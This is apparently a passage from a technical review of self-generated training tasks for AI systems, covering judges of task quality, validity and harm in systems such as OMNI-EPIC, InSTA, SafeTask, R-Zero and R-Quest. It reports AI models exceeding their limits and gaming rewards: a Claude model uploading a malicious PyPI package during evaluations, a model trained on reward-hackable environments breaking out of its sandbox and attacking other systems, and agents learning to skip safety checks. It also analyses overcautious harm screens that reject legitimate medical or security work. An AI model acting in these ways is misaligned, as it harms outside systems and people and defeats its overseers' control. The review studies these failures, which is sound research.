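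They also found that models' ratings of interest closely track their ratings of difficulty. The R² between the two ratings was 0.47 for the average person and at least 0.9 for reasoning models. Such a judge would mostly duplicate the solve rate, and could favour broken tasks that only look hard. They did not test GPT-4o, but OMNI-EPIC's prompt could lead to the same confusion because it accepts "not too easy" as a reason to call a task interesting.

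People also disagree about how fun a game is. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 246 people judged how fun unfamiliar games would be, and their answers varied more than other people's estimates of the games' expected payoffs. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models with people on 121 games and finds that some models match people's judgments of fun better than others. Reasoning models did not consistently match them better than non-reasoning models.

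A single judge's yes or no does not show this variety. Most of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested did not reproduce the spread of human ratings, but a pool of four models matched it about as closely as two halves of the human group matched each other. OMNI-EPIC could also pool several judges, although none of these studies tested robot tasks.

### A successor without the judge

Two of OMNI-EPIC's creators later helped build a system that has no judge of whether tasks are interesting. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) train a solver to play Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. A language model writes modified versions of the game as practice levels. The system runs each level briefly and discards those whose code crashes. It builds new levels from old ones that score well on p(1 − p), where p is the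 solver's success rate, so the score is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

Because the goal is fixed, Mitsides and colleagues can test whether the practice levels help the solver play the ordinary game, which the proposer cannot change. OMNI-EPIC has no final task, so it needs some other idea of which skills are worth learning. On 1,024 unseen worlds, Mitsides and colleagues' solver scored 48.55, against 41.59 for the best existing method they tested. When they chose the old levels at random, the score fell only to 46.44, but the success rate at defeating one late-game enemy dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%. When the proposer received no information about the solver's performance or earlier levels, the score was 41.12, so the ability to write levels was not enough by itself.

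Like other measures of difficulty, this score does not distinguish a level decided by luck from one at the edge of the solver's ability. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also checking whether the success rate is changing. They still consider distinguishing useful stepping stones from distractions an open problem, the one OMNI's judge was meant to solve.

### An instruction about harm, but no check

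OMNI-EPIC has no harm screen. The proposer's prompt requires that its designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". The prompts for writing and repairing the environments do not repeat this requirement, and the judge's prompt does not mention harm. A harmful task could therefore pass because it is novel or fun to watch, unless one of the models rejected it without being instructed to.

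The safeguard thus depends on the proposer following its instructions, and the debris task shows that it doesn't always. This mattered little in the experiments, where a toy robot moved around a simulator. But Faldor and colleagues hope to eventually let the system write any code, including code that downloads, installs and modifies other software. A harmful task could then do damage outside the simulation while the solver was still training on it.

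## InSTA and SafeTask: screening agent tasks for harm

An agent that trains on live websites can post comments, place orders or download malicious files, so its designers have more reason to screen its tasks for harm than the designers of OMNI-EPIC, whose robot could only knock over simulated boxes. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) describe InSTA, a system that writes tasks for web agents across about 150,000 live sites, and test its harm screen against human labels. For SafeTask, a newer set of tasks for teaching agents caution, a separate judge reviewed the proposer's drafts, but nearly all its rejections were for invalidity rather than harm.

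### How InSTA writes and screens tasks

InSTA starts with the million most prominent sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The proposer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives only a site's address and answers with either a short task or "N/A". For Amazon, the task might be to find the price of a particular monitor. The same model therefore proposes tasks and screens for harm in a single answer.

Under the prompt, the model should answer "N/A" if a site has adult, unsafe or harmful content, or if the model is unsure. It should also answer "N/A" if a site requires an account or is not meant for human visitors, such as a server that only delivers files to other sites. Both examples of rejected sites in the system prompt are technical cases like these. An "N/A" therefore does not show whether the model detected harm. Llama answered "N/A" for about 85% of the sites, which left 146,746 sites with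 one task each.

Llama then attempted these tasks in a browser and, given another prompt, judged whether each attempt succeeded. Trabucco and colleagues kept 7,463 attempts that the judge rated with full confidence, that took at least three actions and that ran into no errors. They trained smaller agents on most of these. The filters would remove many of the file servers that the screen missed, because such servers tend to return errors, but they would not remove a harmful site that works normally.

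### The test on 100 sites

To test the screen, Trabucco and colleagues used the criteria in the prompt to choose 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable sites. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| Screen | Unsuitable sites rejected, of 50 | Suitable sites rejected, of 50 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 15 | 85% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 5 | 95% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
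| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 2 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Human annotator | 42 | 17 | 75% | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Llama rejected 65 sites, including all 50 unsuitable ones. Its recall, the share of unsuitable sites that it rejected, was therefore 50 of 50, and its precision, the share of rejected sites that were unsuitable, was 50 of 65.

All three models beat the human annotator, a single non-expert who had to judge each site by its address without opening it. The models worked under the same restriction, so the comparison mostly measures who recognises more web addresses. A reviewer who could open the sites might do much better.

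The perfect recall is also uncertain, because a screen that misses 5% of unsuitable sites would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time. The evidence about harmful sites is weaker still, because the results combine all the reasons for calling a site unsuitable. If 20 of the 50 were harmful, a screen that misses 10% of harmful sites would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

### From a hundred sites to a million

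Half of the test sites were unsuitable, but the share among the million sites was probably higher. If Llama performed as it did on the test sites, rejecting every unsuitable site and 30% of suitable ones, the 146,746 sites it accepted would be 70% of the suitable ones. The million sites would then include about 210,000 suitable sites, of which Llama wrongly rejected about 63,000, and about 790,000 unsuitable ones.

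With so many unsuitable sites, even a low miss rate matters. If Llama missed 1% of them, it would accept about 8,000, which would make up more than 5% of the accepted sites. If it missed 5%, they would make up about 29%. Most would presumably be login pages and file servers, not harmful sites. A test on 50 unsuitable sites cannot rule out either miss rate, since a screen that misses 1% would still get a perfect score about 60% of the time. Trabucco and colleagues could have measured the share of unsuitable sites more directly by having people open and label a random sample of the accepted sites.

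### Harmless sites and harmful actions

The test screens sites by their address and does not check individual tasks, so it cannot rule out harmful tasks on a harmless site. For example, InSTA's prompts list PyPI, the public repository for Python software, as a suitable site, with the example task of finding the most downloaded package for data analysis. PyPI can also be used for harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

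InSTA reduces this risk in other ways. It prompts the proposer to write only tasks that involve looking something up, without logging in or changing anything on the site. The agent may take at most ten actions per site, and training on recorded attempts requires no further visits. However, the agent can still click buttons and fill in forms, and Trabucco and colleagues do not report how often a task or an attempt broke the rule against changing a site.

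InSTA did check whether the tasks were feasible, which is part of validity. On a different set of 100 sites already judged suitable, people could complete 75% of Llama's tasks and 89% of Gemini's. InSTA used Llama as its proposer, so a quarter of the tasks its proposer wrote for these sites were invalid.

Trabucco and colleagues never trained the proposer, so their test does not show how well the screen would work if the proposer were trained. InSTA's design would be especially fragile because the proposer is also the harm screen, and it rejects a site by answering "N/A". A reward for useful tasks would give nothing for "N/A", so training would make the model less likely to reject a site. A system that trains its proposer would at least need to screen sites with a separate, frozen copy of the model.

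### SafeTask's writer and reviewer

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, built SafeTask to train agents to check before they do something irreversible. Every user request in it is ordinary. In one task, the user asks the agent to shut down four programs on a test cluster, a group of computers used for testing. This is usually safe, but in 10% of episodes the label "qa", which should refer to the test cluster, points to the cluster that runs the live business. The agent can find this out by using a checking tool before it shuts anything down.

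Claude Sonnet writes the tasks, and Claude Opus, a stronger model, reviews them against nine criteria. One criterion requires the content to be benign and realistic. Most of the others concern validity. For example, the numbers must be correct, the checking tool must return concrete evidence, and the disaster must be impossible to undo. A rejected task gets one rewrite and a second review. Software then recalculates the rewards and replays a direct and a careful solution to each task.

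Of 1,279 drafts for training, 764 passed the review and 752 of those passed the software checks. Another 166 tasks from a pilot brought the training set to 918.

Dong and colleagues report that, of the 515 rejected drafts, 259 failed because the supposed disaster could be undone, 239 because the checking tool's output gave no concrete evidence or contradicted the story, and 14 because the agent could have inferred the hazard without checking. If each draft counts under one reason, only three rejections remain for the other six criteria, including the one about benign content.

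The 40% rejection rate therefore shows how hard it is to write a consistent task with a hidden hazard. It doesn't show that the reviewer can detect harmful tasks, because the reviewer may have received hardly any. Dong and colleagues fixed each task's business domain and hazard type in advance, so Sonnet had little opportunity to write something harmful. They report no human audit of accepted or rejected tasks, so the reviewer's precision and recall are unknown for both harm and validity.

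### What a rewrite could select for

A rewrite can address the reviewer's objection without repairing the task. The most common objection in SafeTask was that the disaster could be undone, and the easiest fix is to add a sentence saying that there are no backups. Seven of the ten published tasks include such a statement in the text that the agent reads. In one, the system has no recycle bin and keeps no old versions, and someone has shredded the paper originals.

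The sentences about missing backups may have been in the first drafts, since a task needs an irreversible disaster to be accepted. They appear whether or not the hazard is present, so an agent cannot use them to tell whether it is. But an agent could learn to check only when its instructions mention missing backups. SafeTask's test tasks would not reveal this habit, because they come from the same writer and reviewer as the training tasks. Dong and colleagues trained separate agents for their other two safety benchmarks, so those results do not test for it either. Removing the sentences from the test prompts would show whether the agents still check.

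A rewrite may get a task through a harm screen by changing the explanation but keeping the harmful action. Suppose the reviewer rejects a task in which the agent copies a colleague's private messages. The writer could add that the colleague is under investigation and that a manager has approved the search. This might make the task legitimate, or it might only make it acceptable to the reviewer while the agent practises the same steps. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of the 764 accepted drafts passed only after a rewrite, or why those drafts failed the first time. Any tasks borderline for harm would most likely be in that group.

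### Benign tasks that teach recklessness

SafeTask also provides evidence that a task with benign content can teach an agent to cause harm. Dong and colleagues trained three models on SafeTask with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that maximises average reward. They also trained the same models with their own method, TAP, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Of the test episodes that contained a hazard, the table gives the share in which the agent caused harm.

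| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

With GRPO, the agents learned to skip the check. Each check reduces the reward, and the disaster is rare enough that acting directly earns more reward on average. Dong and colleagues selected only tasks with this property, so ordinary tasks may have a weaker effect. Even so, the same tasks made agents more dangerous under one training method and less dangerous under another. A judge that reads only the task's text would give the same verdict in both cases. To predict what agents will learn from the task, the judge would also need information about the reward and how training uses it.

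### The cost of rejecting too much

Trabucco and colleagues argue that recall matters most for a safety filter, because a harmful task that gets past it can do damage during training or teach the solver to do damage later. Wrongly rejecting a site seems less serious, especially when Common Crawl lists more than 300 million sites. The researchers therefore consider Llama good enough, although it rejected 15 of 50 suitable sites.

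How much these errors matter depends on how they are spread across subjects. If Llama rejected 30% of suitable sites on every subject, the agent would have fewer tasks but about the same mix. But the agent could lose most of its practice in medicine or computer security if the errors were concentrated there. A judge could easily make such errors, since a guide to drug doses or a report on a software flaw uses many of the same words as a harmful text.

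The test provides little evidence either way. The suitable sites included a breast cancer charity, a children's hospital and a state health department, but no site devoted to computer security. Trabucco and colleagues do not report which suitable sites each model rejected. Health information was among the largest categories of accepted tasks, so the screen did not exclude medicine entirely.

An overcautious screen could also remove the tasks that make agents safer. Many SafeTask tasks involve deleting data or shutting down servers, and a judge that rejected every task with a possible disaster would reject all of them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of such material can greatly affect safety. The study trained a computer-use agent on 2,740 recorded attempts at tasks. In 81 of these, the agent refused because the request was harmful or because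 there was no safe way to complete the task. Without those 81, the trained agent avoided causing harm on a safety benchmark only 13.0% of the time, down from 66.3%. The benchmark also gives credit when an agent fails for lack of skill, but the agent trained without the refusals was slightly better at ordinary tasks, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the drop.

Kang and colleagues selected the refusal examples by hand. They also generated tasks with hazards such as phishing pages and notes containing malicious instructions, and made the environment safer instead of removing these tasks. In the tasks with malicious notes, they replaced destructive tools with harmless imitations that only record whether the agent used them. A dangerous task that passes screening can then do less damage during training, so the designers have less reason to reject doubtful tasks that may be safe.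 But the agent could still learn something harmful, so they also needed a reward or a filter that counts using the destructive tool as a failure.

### How Anthropic reviews its training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reviews its reinforcement learning environments, which combine tasks with the settings and rewards used in training. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, and people decided what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic does not state how many of the environments a language model wrote.

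In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because they were misconfigured, contained broken tasks or allowed reward hacking, and it kept them out of training until their owners fixed them. These problems mostly concern validity, or rewards that the solver can earn by cheating. After the cybersecurity incidents came to light in July, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still waiting for manual review.

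Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not explain why, but low precision can make this mistake more likely. Precision depends on how common the problem is as well as on the screen. If one task in a hundred were harmful, a screen with Llama's error rates in the InSTA test would flag about 31 of every hundred tasks, and only one of those would be harmful. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 30 flags for every real one may well start to dismiss the real ones too.

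To test what models learn from flawed environments, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the original model nor the public Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. So a model can learn harmful behaviour from an environment that contains no harmful request. It may be enough that the model can earn the reward by cheating, which a harm screen that looks only for dangerous content would not detect.

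The experiment used a concentrated set of flawed environments, so it does not show how much harm a few would do in a normal training mix. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents. But when it later examined its training for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its surroundings were real, it found no single root cause.

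## R-Zero and R-Quest: invalid questions with and without a validity judge

Neither InSTA nor SafeTask trained its proposer. R-Zero, a mathematics system, trains its proposer but has no judge, and R-Quest adds a validity judge to almost the same loop. Li and colleagues, who built R-Quest, had a stronger model check samples of questions from both systems, which shows what a proposer learns with and without a judge.

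### How R-Zero rewards and filters questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and no supplied questions or answers. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the questions that pass a filter.

The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer is the pseudo-label. If s is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, the difficulty term that *CasePlay* also uses, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the proposer earns 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and nothing when all ten do. Huang and colleagues put the peak at one half because theoretical work suggests that a solver learns most from questions it gets right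 half the time. But s only measures agreement, so a question with no right answer can also earn a high reward if the solver's answers are split.

The filter also uses s, mainly to drop questions that are too easy or too hard. Huang and colleagues describe keeping questions with three to seven matching answers, while Li and colleagues, who ran the released code, give the range as 0.3 to 0.8. Huang and colleagues think the filter also controls quality implicitly, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. When they switched it off, the solver's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 on mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning.

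Three rounds of R-Zero raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by about 6.5 points on seven mathematics benchmarks. Performance then dropped sharply, and smaller models declined sooner. The pseudo-labels had already been getting worse during those three rounds, matching GPT-4o's answers 79% of the time in the first and 63% in the third.

Huang and colleagues attribute the worse labels to harder questions. One fixed solver gave the same answer as GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third's. This comparison treats GPT-4o's answers as correct, but a broken question has no correct answer. If the solver and GPT-4o answer such a question differently, the question looks hard. *DARC* (2026) also describes a reproduction of R-Zero in which difficulty did not rise steadily from round to round.

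A published example shows how easy it is to confuse the two. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a later variant of R-Zero, lists five number theory questions to illustrate how R-Zero's questions grow more sophisticated. The fifth calls n "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n) by each divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, where φ(n) counts the whole numbers up to n that share no factor with it. The question asks for the smallest such n with one further property. But 1 divides every n, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so no super-divisible number exists.

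### The audit of R-Zero's questions

In an audit published in October 2026, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, sampled 200 questions from each round and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, assess whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the filter, 27.64% were valid. Nearly three quarters of the questions the solver trained on in that round therefore had no correct answer, so the labels assigned by vote could not be right.

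The filter formula given earlier lets us calculate relative pass rates from the change in odds. The odds that a round-five question was valid fell from 0.65 (39.5 to 60.5) before the filter to 0.38 (27.64 to 72.36) after it. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.7, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

If the filtered questions came from the same sample of 200, these percentages are only possible if the filter passed 34 of 79 valid questions (43%) and 89 of 121 invalid ones (74%). With so few questions, the true ratio of the invalid pass rate to the valid pass rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.3, but a filter that improved validity would have a ratio below 1.

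The likely reason is that the solver answers easy valid questions the same way every time, so the filter drops them, while its answers to invalid questions vary enough to fall within the accepted range. Huang and colleagues were right that the filter can catch questions so broken that hardly any answers agree, but most of the invalid questions were evidently not that broken. The filter may still help the solver by selecting for difficulty, which would explain why switching it off lowered the scores.

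The proposer lowered question validity more than the filter did. Between rounds one and five, the odds that an unfiltered question was valid fell by a factor of five, and the filter reduced the odds by a further factor of 1.7.

A different measure of uncertainty would not necessarily help exclude invalid questions. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for questions on which three solvers give different final answers. After one round, its solver scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's on competition mathematics. But a missing condition can make three models disagree just as it can split one model's answers, and the reward does not check for missing conditions.

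### What happened when the questions were repaired

To test whether invalid questions hurt the solver, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, while in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. Solvers trained on the two sets performed similarly early in training and then diverged. The solver trained on repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the other solver and 46.17 for the untrained model. Training on the set that was 40% invalid therefore raised the average by only 0.37 points.

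The repair removed 507 invalid questions and added 507 valid ones. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would have shown whether training on the invalid questions harmed the solver or was merely wasted.

Invalid questions are probably not the only cause of R-Zero's collapse. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 70.6% of its pseudo-labels were still correct. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% were correct. They suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces its diversity and amplifies its biases.

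### How R-Quest judges a question

R-Quest uses the solver as the judge. Before the loop starts, Li and colleagues train the solver to answer valid questions and to write INVALID for the rest. They took these questions from R-Zero's training sets, and GPT-5.6-Sol labelled them and wrote the reference answers. The training portion has 802 valid and 1,141 invalid questions. Across the whole labelled set, the most common flaws were contradictions (28.9%), problems with no solution (27.5%) and ambiguity (23.9%).

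The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, 0 for a wrong answer, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid question. Suppose a question is invalid with probability v, and the solver would answer it correctly with probability c if it were valid. The average reward is v − 0.5(1 − v) for rejecting and (1 − v)c for answering. If the solver has no chance of finding the answer (c = 0), rejecting has the higher average reward once v exceeds one third. If it is certain to answer a valid question correctly (c = 1), v must exceed 0.6. The prompt includes an instruction not to reject a question merely because it is difficult, but the reward favors rejecting difficult questions at a lower probability of invalidity than easy ones.

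During the loop, the solver examines each new question nine times. If the share of INVALID responses, u, is more than half, the proposer's reward is 0.5 − u, so a question with seven INVALID responses earns −0.28. Otherwise the question passes, and the solver answers it ten more times under an ordinary prompt. The proposer then earns the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is half of R-Zero's difficulty reward. Because this reward does not depend on u, a question with four INVALID responses can earn as much as one with none, and the proposer has no direct incentive to avoid tasks of borderline validity.

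A question must also pass a novelty gate to earn the difficulty reward. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others drawn at random from the same batch. If any of them is the same type of exercise, the reward is zero. When a type makes up a share p of the batch, a question of that type passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for a share of 10% and 6% for a share of 30%.

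R-Quest also uses the validity verdict as a filter. The solver trains on generated questions only if they pass the majority vote and then R-Zero's agreement filter, and the answers are still pseudo-labels. In every round, a tenth of the solver's training data comes from the set that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, to preserve its ability to reject invalid questions. Several systems train the judge alongside the proposer, but R-Quest's judge also continues to train on labels from outside the loop.

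### Ten rounds with the judge

Li and colleagues ran both systems for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero's average on the mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, below the untrained model's 46.17. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's peak in every round and finished at 51.92, its best result.

GPT-5.6-Sol also assessed 200 of R-Quest's questions per round. It judged 88.0% of them valid in round one and between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four onwards. In round ten, 49.0% of R-Zero's questions were valid, somewhat more than in round five, but its majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of the valid questions, compared with 54.69% for R-Quest. R-Quest's labels were still much less reliable than its questions, since the majority vote was wrong on almost half of the valid ones.

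Li and colleagues also removed parts of R-Quest. The table gives each version's best average in each subject.

| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |
| No novelty feedback | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| No validity feedback | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| Both, with the validity judge frozen | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |

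Comparing only the best scores makes the validity judge look less important than it is. In the ten-round runs, the version without validity feedback collapsed in the later rounds, while the version without novelty feedback declined only mildly and stayed above the untrained model.

In mathematics, the version with a frozen validity judge scored 0.34 points lower on average than the version without validity feedback. A drop would be expected if the proposer gradually found the mistakes of a judge that never changed, but this one is small and comes entirely from one benchmark. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, the frozen-judge version scored 8.02 and the version without validity feedback 13.54. On the other six mathematics benchmarks, the frozen-judge version was ahead by about half a point on average, and it was also ahead on code and general reasoning. The frozen judge clearly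 helped less than the one that kept training, but it is much less clear that it was worse than having no judge.

Even the shortfall against full R-Quest has two possible explanations. The proposer may have exploited the frozen judge, or the judge may have been less accurate without the improvement from further training. Benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right. If the share of questions that GPT-5.6-Sol rated valid fell each round while the frozen judge accepted more questions, that would point to exploitation.

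### Did the proposer learn what the judge was for?

On 297 held-out labelled questions, the solver's balanced accuracy as a judge rose from 64.80% before the loop to 72.93% in round ten. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid questions accepted and the share of invalid ones rejected. The round-ten solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid questions, so it must have accepted only 59.5% of the valid ones.

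The judge misses about one invalid question in seven. From round four onwards, GPT-5.6-Sol found that between 2.5% and 5.5% of the proposer's questions were invalid, in samples taken before the filter removed any. A proposer that had learned only to get questions past the judge could have produced a much higher share by writing the kinds of invalid question that the judge tends to miss. This proposer had mostly stopped writing invalid questions, including those kinds, which is good evidence that a proposer trained with an imperfect judge can learn to write valid questions and not just ones the judge accepts.

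R-Quest's training was long enough for drift to appear. R-Zero's proposer trained for the same number of steps per round, and most of its questions were invalid by round five.

In the invented example from the section on filters and rewards, a rare family of missed tasks became dominant under similar conditions. Most of the valid tasks there were easy and earned little, whereas R-Quest's proposer can earn the maximum of 0.5 with a valid question of the right difficulty. Once it writes such questions regularly, a broken question earns no more than a valid one. The novelty gate would also limit a missed family of similar questions by cutting its reward as it grew. And the judge kept changing, so a mistake that earned the proposer a reward in one round might not in the next. Li and colleagues' experiments do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

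If the judge had the same error rates on a pool that was 96% valid, most of its mistakes would have been rejections of valid questions, and about nine in ten of the questions it rejected would have been valid. These error rates come from R-Zero's questions, so they may be different for R-Quest's. Rejecting valid questions could push the proposer away from ones that look strange or are very hard. But the proposer evidently did not end up writing only trivial questions, since the solver's majority answer was still wrong on almost half of the valid questions in round ten.

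The judge's verdict affected the proposer's reward and determined which questions the solver saw. Li and colleagues switched off both uses of the verdict together, so their comparison cannot separate their effects. The improvement in the unfiltered questions probably came from the reward, while the solver's stability may have come more from the filter. In Pu and colleagues' experiments with Python programs, a strict gate kept training stable under every reward they tried, even though the gate's verdict did not affect the proposer's reward.

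### The same model supplied the labels and the audit

The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the judge's training questions and also audited R-Quest's questions for validity. If it tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, such as a divisor of 1 that makes a definition impossible to satisfy, it would label questions with that flaw as valid, and the judge would learn to accept them. The proposer could then write more of them without penalty, and the audit would count them as valid too. A valid share of 97% shows that the proposer meets GPT-5.6-Sol's standard of validity, which is broader than the small judge's verdict but may still differ from actual validity.

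GPT-5.6-Sol's assessments of R-Quest's new questions played no part in the reward, but the audit is not independent of the judge's training. A model from another company, or a few mathematicians working through a hundred of the accepted questions from round ten, could test whether GPT-5.6-Sol and the judge miss the same errors.

The benchmark scores are some evidence that most of R-Quest's questions were valid, because they rely on existing problems and answers, not on GPT-5.6-Sol. If most of the questions had been broken in ways that GPT-5.6-Sol missed, the solver would probably not have kept its gains for ten rounds. But a tenth of the solver's training data carried labels and reference answers from a much stronger model, which R-Zero's solver didn't have. The initial training on this data added only 0.9 points in mathematics, but repeating it every round could have kept the solver stable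 even if the judge had contributed nothing. A run with the repeated data and no judge would show whether the data alone was enough.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a validity check that involves no language model. The proposer writes an integral and its solution, and a computer algebra program differentiates the solution and checks that the result matches the original expression. The proposer earns one minus the solve rate if the pair passes and nothing if it fails. This reward is highest for questions the solver never gets right, so an unreliable check would risk rewarding invalid questions.

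After three rounds, Lai and colleagues' solver averaged 51.0% on a set of competition integrals, compared with 30.5% for R-Zero and 28.8% for the untrained model. Their solver also trained on checked answers, while R-Zero's had only majority votes, so validity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result supports the view that R-Zero suffers from the lack of a validity check, and this evidence doesn't rely on GPT-5.6-Sol. Lai and colleagues also report gains on general mathematics, where no program can do the checking, so they used a language model as the judge. Li and colleagues identify that judge as GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the solver.

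### Repeated questions that escape a wording check

R-Zero's other weakness is repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, and penalizes each question by its group's share of the batch. Rewording a question can move it into a different group. If variants of one exercise made up 30% of a batch, each would lose 0.3 if they formed a single group, but only about 0.014 if they were spread evenly over 22 groups.

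Li and colleagues found that the most common type of question in R-Zero's fifth round split into 22 such groups. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample. Li, He and colleagues give examples from their own question bank. Three ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and differ only in phrases such as "find the number of ways" and "how many ways are there". Others keep the structure and change the numbers.

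R-Zero's repetition penalty also covers only the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. To measure this, Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share of duplicates in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds, even as the repetition penalty fell. These percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique. The rise is more informative because the prompt was the same in every round.

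R-Diverse compares questions by their solutions instead of their wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model converts the program into a list of numbers for comparison. R-Diverse penalizes the proposer for questions similar to others in the current batch or to those from any earlier round. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver improved in each of five rounds, reaching an average of 52.59 in mathematics, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.07. When Li and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its description, it led R-Zero by less, 49.82 to 49.10.

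R-Quest's novelty gate also compares what the questions ask, but only within a batch. When GPT-5.6-Sol grouped the questions by type, the five most common types made up 24.0% of R-Quest's training questions in round five, compared with 69.0% for R-Zero. The novelty judge was a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, and the proposer had not found a way around it by round five. However, neither the gate nor this measurement would detect a proposer that returned to the previous round's questions. A stricter gate with 16 comparisons produced more varied questions but lower mathematics scores, perhaps because it also rejected harder versions of familiar exercises.

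Novelty checks do not make questions valid. In another of R-Diverse's examples, a mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color from a palette of 10 colors", with no two neighbours matching. Taken literally, this is impossible. Li, He and colleagues treat it as an ordinary colouring problem and a near-duplicate of another about 10 houses. They instruct their coding model to infer the most likely meaning of a flawed question and carry on, which removes the flaw before the questions are compared. R-Diverse also stores the questions that pass the agreement filter as "valid" and reuses them for 30% of the solver's training data, although that filter favoured invalid questions in Li and colleagues' audit.

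R-Diverse improved for five rounds without a validity judge, so reducing repetition evidently helps by itself. But the version of R-Quest with only novelty feedback also beat R-Zero's best score, then collapsed in later rounds. Five rounds may be too few to tell whether R-Diverse would eventually collapse too.

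## Multi-Agent Evolve and J-Zero: judges trained alongside the proposer

Multi-Agent Evolve and J-Zero train the judge alongside the proposer without outside labels. R-Quest's judge also kept learning during the loop, but from questions that a stronger model had labelled. In Multi-Agent Evolve, one small model writes questions, answers them, and judges both the questions and the answers. J-Zero trains a separate judge on pairs of answers produced in the loop, but has no judge for the questions.

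### Why Language Self-Play added a quality score

An earlier system shows why designers wanted a judge of quality. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct act as both the proposer, which wrote instructions, and the solver, which responded to them. The solver's reward came from a reward model, a network trained to score responses roughly as people would. The proposer's reward was the negative of the average score, so it gained whatever the solver lost.

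In some experiments the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. The researchers therefore had a frozen copy of the starting model rate each exchange and added the rating to both players' rewards, so the proposer now gained something when an exchange went well. The rating uses seven yes-or-no criteria. Two concern the instruction, checking whether the task is identifiable and whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the response.

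The measured benefit of the quality score is mixed. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests, the trained model beat the original 40.6% of the time with the score and 40.1% without it, a difference of about four requests. When training started from a model that had already learned from an existing set of instructions, it won 43.1% of the time with the score and 40.0% without it. Neither version collapsed, but Kuba and colleagues had also switched to a more reliable reward model by then, which may have helped prevent collapse.

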